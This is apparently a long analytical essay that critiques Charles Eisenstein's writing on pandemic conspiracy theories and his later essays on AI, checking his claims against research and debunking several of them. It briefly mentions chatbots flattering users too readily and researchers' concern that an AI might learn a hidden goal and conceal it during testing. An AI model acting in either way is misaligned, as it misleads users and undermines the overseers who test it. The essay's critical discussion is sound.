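By May 2020 Fuller was spending much of his time on conspiracy theories. In a film that month he interviewed the researcher Carl Miller, who, according to Rebel Wisdom, called the pandemic the biggest moment in history for such theories. Eisenstein's second essay came out a week later.

In *The Conspiracy Myth*, Eisenstein (2020) points out that powerful people sometimes conspire. He cites Watergate and COINTELPRO, a secret FBI program that spied on civil rights groups and spread lies to divide them. He distinguishes these cases from the much larger theory that an evil cabal runs governments, banks and the media and created or exploited the pandemic to impose a world government. He calls that theory a myth, meaning a story that can carry a truth about society or the mind even if its events never happened.

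Eisenstein thinks belief in conspiracies expresses a justified loss of trust, since officials, companies and journalists have misled people many times. It also expresses a sense that something inhuman governs the world. Believers attribute this to a group of villains, but Eisenstein attributes it to systems such as money and to the belief in separation. If everyone in power believes that more control solves problems, they will act together without meeting to plan it. A former Obama administration official told him that no one was "driving the bus". Eisenstein admits he was a little disappointed, because villains would be easier to remove.

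This is a useful correction to the cabal theory. Before the Iraq war, for example, many journalists repeated weak claims about Iraqi weapons. Eisenstein thinks few of them needed instructions, because they knew which views would help their careers. An outsider could easily mistake this for a plot. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out who knew what. COINTELPRO became public because burglars took files from an FBI office in 1971 and sent them to newspapers.

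Eisenstein also calls the conspiracy myth "neither provable nor falsifiable". The Conspirituality hosts were aghast at this, according to Proactive Progressive Populism. He has a point about the cabal theory, because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. But that is a reason to give the theory less credit, and many of its claims are easy to test. If 5G radio masts caused Covid, Iran should not have had one of the first big outbreaks, since it had almost no 5G. People in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts that spring, perhaps out of sincere distrust, but they were wrong about the masts.

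The essay makes this confusion worse in places. Eisenstein's list of things the official story supposedly hides includes drug companies' influence over their regulators, which is well documented, but also "far-lower-than-hyped death rates" and the idea that disease comes from the terrain. Readers who know that the first is true may trust the others more than they should.

He also exaggerates in saying that public trust in science was "in tatters". In an April 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, 87 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. That share later fell but stayed above 70 percent. Distrust does not always show that an institution has earned it, because people who profit from distrust can also spread it.

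### The critics and his replies

Pinchbeck was an unusual critic because he took conspiracy theories more seriously than Fuller did. When Fuller interviewed him in 2022, Rebel Wisdom noted that Pinchbeck had criticized the channel for neglecting such theories. The notes to the 2020 film do not include his objections to Eisenstein's work.

Jack Adam Weber went through "The Coronation" sentence by sentence. Remski (2020), who co-hosts Conspirituality, reports that Weber wrote more than 10,000 words in response to the 9,000-word essay and found it poorly researched, full of bad logic and romantic about other cultures. The charge of romanticism is fair, because Eisenstein's evidence on how the Q'ero people of Peru approach death is a remark by a doctor friend, and for indigenous childhood he relies on one book by an American.

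Remski argues that the essay works as a retreat for comfortable readers, and that its length and mood persuade them more than its content does. He searched it for words such as "racism", "justice" and "public health" and found none. He counted "our" 66 times and asked who was included. Delivery drivers faced very different risks during the lockdown from people who read essays at home. The question is a sharp one for Eisenstein, who dislikes political talk about what "we" must do.

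Word counts are a poor way to judge an argument, and Remski says he had not read Eisenstein's books. He reports that "poverty" appears once, as something that controlling people hope to eliminate. The word appears twice in the version on Eisenstein's site, where Eisenstein also names poverty among the conditions in which fear and physical illness flourish.

In the second essay, Eisenstein turned the charge of privilege around, writing that lockdowns were devastating the world's poor and that 260 million people, mostly in Africa and South Asia, would face starvation by the end of the year. The World Food Programme had warned of acute food insecurity, which is a broader category than starvation. Still, a policy that suited a rich country could do great harm in a poor one, where a laborer who lost a day's wages could go without food that day.

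When people asked whether he believed the conspiracy theories, Eisenstein also said he was no expert and asked why they wanted his opinion, unless it was to put him on one side of a war. One obvious reason is that someone deciding whether to take a vaccine may want to know if a writer they trust thinks it is contaminated. Eisenstein does sometimes give his opinion, and in the same essay he accepts a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy as literally true.

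Remski interviewed Eisenstein that December in Conspirituality's *Are There Really Two Sides?*. They discussed how much non-experts can know about science and whether left-wing activism and right-wing conspiracy theories can be equally misguided. The hosts called the conversation respectful but robust. Eisenstein later said the criticism had cost him close allies and that he had spent months in despair. In *The Space Between Stories*, he recalls wondering whether "it is I who has gone mad, not the world".

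### Conspirituality

The podcast takes its name from a 2011 article by Charlotte Ward and David Voas, who used "conspirituality" for a mixture of New Age spirituality and conspiracy theory. Its two core beliefs are that a secret group controls society or is trying to, and that humanity is going through a great change of consciousness. The philosopher Jules Evans quotes their definition in *Conspirituality*, an April 2020 essay from Queen Mary University of London. He adds that two later scholars, Egil Asprem and Asbjørn Dyrendal, thought the mixture was much older and traced it to the occult movements of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

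Conspirituality's *Coronation for Whom?* asks how Eisenstein can endorse conspirituality while seeming to take it apart. Only half of the term's definition fits him well. He says plainly that no cabal is needed to explain events and that removing one would change little, but he does believe in a great change of consciousness. He ends "The Coronation" by suggesting that the virus may be an initiation, bringing humanity new genetic information and "esoteric" codes, though there is no good evidence for either.

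Evans helps explain why the two beliefs mix so easily. He describes a euphoric state in which everything is connected and the universe is leading humanity to a better age, and a paranoid one in which everything is connected and demons are in charge. In both states, people attribute too much to design and too little to chance. Eisenstein comes close to the euphoric version when he writes of "an organizing intelligence behind the events of our lives".

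His reading list also favored the conspiracy theorists more than his argument did. He asked people on each side to spend time with the best minds on the other and praised the sincerity of mainstream scientists. But he named none of those scientists, and he recommended Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and three doctors as dissenters. He also complained that people knew Judy Mikovits, a former virus researcher then famous for the conspiracy film *Plandemic*, only through her debunkers. The journal *Science* had retracted her best-known paper in 2011 after other laboratories could not reproduce its results. Viewers would have been more likely to learn this from a debunker than from the film.

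### Fuller's investigations

Fuller worked differently when he investigated London Real that May. In the channel's April interview, Icke had called Covid a hoax and said 5G was designed for a "mass cull". YouTube removed the video. London Real's owner, Brian Rose, then asked the public to fund a "Digital Freedom Platform" and raised nearly $1 million in just over a week. Fuller compared the claims made to donors with company records and other documents, and concluded that many did not appear consistent with them. According to Rebel Wisdom, Fuller and another YouTuber had asked Rose for a response ten times by the time of a follow-up film on 20 May and had received none.

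His inquiry into his friends Weinstein and Heying was probably harder, since Rebel Wisdom had hosted a Q&A with Heying a few months before. He checked the vaccine claims from their podcast, Dark Horse, one by one against the evidence. The two had also promoted ivermectin. In 2022 a large trial in Brazil found that the drug did not keep Covid patients out of hospital.

Company records may show whether a fundraiser is honest, but Eisenstein's approach can help explain why thousands of people gave to it so quickly. Many of them probably saw Rose as a man standing up to censors, and YouTube made that story more believable by removing the video. A journalist who understands this may find a better way to reach the donors than calling them stupid. Evans thinks people are more likely to listen to a sympathetic friend from their own circle, and he admits that he had just fallen for a fake story about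 the International Monetary Fund canceling poor countries' debts.

Understanding why people believe something does not show whether it is true. Evans suggests checking the source, asking how likely the claim is, looking for evidence against it and being ready to find out that one was wrong. Eisenstein advises people to look for actions that make sense "no matter which side is right". Some actions do, such as opening a window or bringing food to a neighbor, but whether to take a vaccine depends on which side is right.

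## From control to AI: Eisenstein's later essays and talks, 2022 to 2026

Rebel Wisdom's account of AI came from Schmachtenberger rather than Eisenstein. In August 2022, shortly before it closed, the channel released his *In Search of the Third Attractor*, two films that run to four and a half hours. An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In Part 1, Schmachtenberger (2022) says that technology is rapidly increasing people's power to create and destroy, and that this makes either chaotic breakdown or oppressive control likely. Governments may build that control to prevent the breakdown. The third attractor is his name for a future that avoids both.

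AI takes up about ten minutes of the first film, just before a longer discussion of multipolar traps. In such a trap, each competitor must do something that harms everyone, because those who hold back lose. Suppose two AI companies can each test a new model for six months or release it immediately. The table gives invented scores for one of the companies.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases at once |
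|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company releases at once** | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by releasing at once than by testing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both rush and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had tested. The chapter list for Schmachtenberger's *In Search of the Third Attractor* shows that he looks for a way out in new systems of governance and collective intelligence, but not in a benevolent dictatorship.

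Eisenstein would rather change what the competitors want. If each company valued its rival's score as much as its own, which is close to what interbeing means, testing would always be the better choice. But a company with this outlook would score 0 against a rival that only wanted to win. Almost everyone would therefore have to adopt the outlook, or the companies would need an agreement they could enforce.

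Eisenstein knows that rules shape behavior. In his August 2026 talk with Hagens on The Great Simplification, he described 150 people playing musical chairs with 140 chairs, where anyone left standing can't feed their children. An economist and a biologist watching the shoving conclude that people are selfish by nature, but the shortage of chairs has made them act that way. He also said that everyone could understand such a system and still fail to change it. Benjamin Life, in *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, equates Schmachtenberger's third attractor with Eisenstein's "more beautiful world". The two men want a similar future, but Schmachtenberger says more about how rivals might agree to stop racing.

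### The 2023 trialogue

*On the cusp* is a written debate about AI between Eisenstein, Tam Hunt and Freely that ran for several months and ended in spring 2023. Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, calls his friend Freely a "healing artist" with a scientific background. Eisenstein joined halfway through. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

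Hunt wanted a moratorium because he feared that dictators would use AI for surveillance and that nobody could control machines far more intelligent than people. Freely replied that armies would keep developing AI in secret, that existing models were already disruptive, and that benevolent AI might be the best defense against harmful AI. Eisenstein didn't take a side. He suggested judging any policy by whether it creates more social and ecological relationships, though he admitted that close ties can also produce a mob. It's a pity he didn't address the moratorium, because a pause would rely on the measurement and force he distrusts to restrain a technology he thinks people may misuse.

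Eisenstein himself argued that AI turns one set of data into another, so it suits needs that people can quantify but misses whatever they can't. He warned that people who forget this will hand policing, credit and government to machines that leave out what can't be quantified. He concluded that AI could not do most of the important tasks well, because "intelligence is not computation".

The warning about policing is sensible, but the limit doesn't follow. A poem may have qualities that nobody can measure, yet it consists of letters, which a computer can produce. The machine only has to find a good arrangement of them, and it may do so without measuring everything the poem means to a reader.

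Eisenstein also considered John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. Eisenstein rejected the argument because the whole room might understand even if the man didn't. He expected a machine that really understood to resemble a brain, and thought people would then no longer know how it worked. He found that hopeful, since it might help them imagine a society without control from the top. Not knowing how a machine works is also a safety problem, because developers who can't tell why a system acts as it does will struggle to predict what it will do next.

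### Lost skills and sameness

Eisenstein told Hagens that his last three essays on AI belong together. The first, "Intelligence in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", dates from about early 2025, and the journal Kosmos reprinted it as *Have We Outsourced Our Thinking?*. Eisenstein argues that people lose abilities they hand over. Cooking led to weaker jaws, drivers who follow GPS on every trip stop learning their way around, and someone who always asks AI for a summary will get worse at finding the main point. He grants that writing weakened memory but made new kinds of thought possible.

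Recent studies support much of this:

- **Doctors:** In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the doctors began using AI for other patients. The share in which they found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomized, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the fall.
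- **Pupils:** Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized trial with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, also published in 2025. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems in mathematics, then 17 percent worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.
- **Programmers:** In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a randomized trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for the others. Those who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code.

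The loss therefore depends a good deal on how people use the tool, which Eisenstein's comparison with unused muscles leaves out.

Eisenstein takes his title from Walter Benjamin, a German critic who argued in 1935 that photographs and films lack the "aura" of a painting, which exists in one place and bears the marks of its own history. Eisenstein thinks AI destroys whatever aura was left, since a film at least recorded actors who existed. Benjamin partly welcomed the loss because it would break the hold of tradition, but Eisenstein fears that it leaves people easy to manipulate. He concludes that they again have to know and trust whoever sends them a picture, which is good advice that journalists already follow.

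He also expects AI to entrench conventional opinion. Developers tune their models towards approved views, the training data consists mostly of mainstream ideas, and even the orderly prose of chatbots reflects the habits of the educated classes. He goes too far when he says that a chatbot may not discuss cold fusion or water memory even on request. Chatbots readily explain both, and many are too quick to agree with whatever a user believes.

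Eisenstein's claim that AI produces sameness is better supported. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were more alike. Eisenstein also describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a model on images of handwritten digits it had generated. After thirty rounds, every digit was the same blob. He thinks mixing in the original data only delays this, but Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the errors stay limited if developers keep all the original data and add the generated data to it.

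At the end of the essay, Eisenstein turns to alignment, the problem of making AI act in people's interests. He calls it the latest form of an "original alignment problem", the problem of keeping a society's words, money and measures connected to what they stand for. He imagines AI running factories and governments by measures of success that no longer have anything to do with human welfare. AI researchers share this worry about systems that pursue a badly chosen target, but they also worry that a system might learn a goal nobody gave it and hide this during testing. Better measures or more contact with nature would not prevent that. Eisenstein mentions the danger of AI as "an autonomous agent" only in passing, and he doesn't discuss human extinction or propose any law.

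### Chatbots as oracles

The second essay, probably from the middle of 2025, is the strangest. Friends had told Eisenstein that they were reaching spirits through chatbots. Eisenstein, in *The Staggering Implications of Non-Deterministic AI (Part 1)*, thinks that some of them were having psychotic breaks but that others may have been right. His argument has five steps:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one with a string of seemingly random numbers.
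2. That string depends on a starting number, the "seed", which the computer draws from physical noise such as heat.
3. The noise depends on quantum events, which no earlier physical state fully determines.
4. Consciousness can influence quantum events.
5. A spirit could therefore choose the seed, and through it the reply.

He believes something similar happens when he tosses coins to consult the I Ching, a Chinese book of divination he has used for thirty years. He sees the AI as a "vehicle of consciousness" but doesn't think it is conscious itself.

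The first two steps are roughly right, although he misidentifies the seed in his example. He generates a list of numbers by multiplying by 5, adding 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16. He treats the 5 and the 16 as the seed, but the seed is the first number on the list.

The fourth step is the weak one. Eisenstein calls the research on minds and random number generators "large and persuasive". Holger Bösch and colleagues combined 380 such experiments in 2006 and found a tiny effect that shrank as the studies got larger, which is the usual pattern when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. Eisenstein also gives the ordinary explanation himself, that strange prompts lead the model to the spiritual writing in its training data. A simple test would be to give some users seeds from the digits of pi, which he accepts are fully determined, and see whether they still reported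 meeting spirits.

Eisenstein's practical advice is better than his theory. He tells readers to be careful when a chatbot claims to be divine, flatters them or draws them away from daily life. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused those signs, but someone in that state is less likely to take his advice after reading that the voice may be real.

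### Company with nobody there

Heartfulness magazine published Eisenstein's "Virtual Intelligence" in two parts, the first in October 2025 and the second in its November issue, *The Divine Flow* (2025). Eisenstein begins by contrasting a good concert, where the band plays to the people in front of it, with a recording, which is played to no one in particular. He thinks that people learn from constant recordings and screens to discount what they see and hear, including real footage of atrocities.

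In the second part, Eisenstein applies this to chatbots that act as friends, therapists and lovers. When people say nobody has ever understood them so well, he answers that "no one is understanding you now, either". A chatbot tends to amplify a shared delusion that a human friend's body and feelings may interrupt. The comfort also wears off, and he compares the user to someone who finds out that a loving partner never felt anything and had learned what to say by watching others.

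Eisenstein imagines a philosopher asking why this matters if the imitation is perfect. He gladly admits that his objection is irrational, because it depends on something that nobody can separate from the relationship and copy. He concedes more than he needs to, because people can reasonably want a friend who cares about them as well as the feeling of having one, just as they want a spouse who is faithful and doesn't only seem so.

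Many people share this preference. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written replies and told some that a person had written them. People found the replies more empathic when they believed this. But unlike the deceived partner, most chatbot users know from the start that they are talking to a machine.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and that the relief recurred each day for a week. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in the same year. Those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and saw other people less, but they chose how much to use it, so they may have used it more because they were lonely. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran month-long randomized trials with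 3,532 people, also in 2025, and their results most closely match Eisenstein's prediction. Chatbots that sought a relationship became less enjoyable over time, yet people grew more attached to them, and heavy use brought no clear benefit to mental or social health. None of these studies lasted long enough to show whether loneliness deepens "sooner or later", as Eisenstein expects.

Eisenstein also says that readers would eventually detect a machine imitating him. When he asked ChatGPT for an essay in his style, he found the result superficial and hackneyed. In 2025, Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues tested AI imitations of fifty award-winning authors. Expert readers strongly preferred human imitations to AI text produced by prompting alone, but they preferred the AI text when the model had been trained on an author's complete works. Eisenstein has published plenty of text for such training.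 His better reason for writing his own essays is that he wants to speak to readers as "one embodied consciousness to another".

Whether a chatbot feels anything is less certain than Eisenstein suggests. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on having a body that has to keep itself going. This is close to Eisenstein's view that sensory experience is the core of intelligence. By contrast, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini based their 2024 argument on global workspace theory, which holds that a mind is conscious when it makes information available to many specialized processes at once. If the theory is right, they think, AI agents built on language models could easily meet the conditions, and some may nearly do so already.

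Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are only role-playing when they claim to have experiences. When they weakened one model's internal features linked to deception and role-play, it made such claims more often. They don't regard this as proof of consciousness, but it makes the comparison with a partner who is pretending less convincing. Eisenstein's certainty that computers have no mind is also odd because he has sensed one in rock. In the 2025 essay on lost skills, he described leaning against a hilltop in Taiwan, feeling "a profound consciousness" in the rock and deciding not to climb higher.

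In *Machines Will Not Replace Us*, Eisenstein adds that AI cannot meet the needs for intimacy, creativity or beauty. This is false if it means that AI can't create anything new. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported that month. But the need to create is partly a need to make something oneself, which a machine's proof or song doesn't satisfy. Eisenstein gives the example of someone knitting a hat for a friend, although a shop sells one as warm for $5. He hopes such needs will provide enough work to prevent mass unemployment, if society values the results. People would also have to be able to afford them, and those who lost their jobs to AI might not.

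### Collapse, stories and intuition

By August 2026, Eisenstein no longer expected collapse to force a change, partly because of AI. He had long argued that growth turns what people do for each other into paid services, and he told Hagens that AI now extends this to thinking, which people lose and then buy back. He called this the "strip mining of the human soul". He sees no point at which the system must stop, because there is always something more to sell, so he thinks people will have to choose to stop it.

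This fits the student who can no longer write an essay without a subscription. It fits less well when AI gives people help they never had, as when a tenant who can't afford a lawyer asks a chatbot to explain an eviction notice. Eisenstein seems to accept that AI has such uses. He said he uses it all the time, is "not anti-AI" and considers it the most profound invention since the printing press, though he thinks nobody yet knows what it is for.

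Hagens raised a common criticism with Eisenstein, that work on stories doesn't clearly explain how it would change institutions. Eisenstein replied that this would be fair if he only talked about stories, but that telling new ones changes the world because people cooperate through shared agreements. A cement truck arrives at a building site because its driver and the builder both accept the story that a house is going up there. When people stop believing in a system, he said, it becomes fragile, and after a shock "nobody tries very hard to bring it back".

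He has a point about fragility. The communist governments of eastern Europe fell quickly in 1989, partly because few people were still willing to defend them. But the cement truck also comes because of a contract, a payment and a court that would enforce both. Hagens made a similar point when he said that most people work to pay the bills, and Eisenstein called that coercion and a substitute for a real answer. Yet coercion can keep a system going for a long time, and a company with investors to repay may stay in the AI race after its staff have stopped believing in it.

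Hagens also asked what happens when intuition runs into "a wall of science". Eisenstein said what feels like intuition is sometimes wishful thinking, and people need humility and honesty to tell the difference. But a sincere person can still be wrong. Earlier in the talk he had cited indigenous people who say the climate is in chaos because miners have taken the gold out of the mountains. He asked who he was to dismiss this and challenged anyone who thinks modern people know better to "prove it". Scientists have a good answer, which is that the carbon that has built up in the air carries the chemical signature of fossil fuels, and the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, the pattern they predicted from greenhouse gases.
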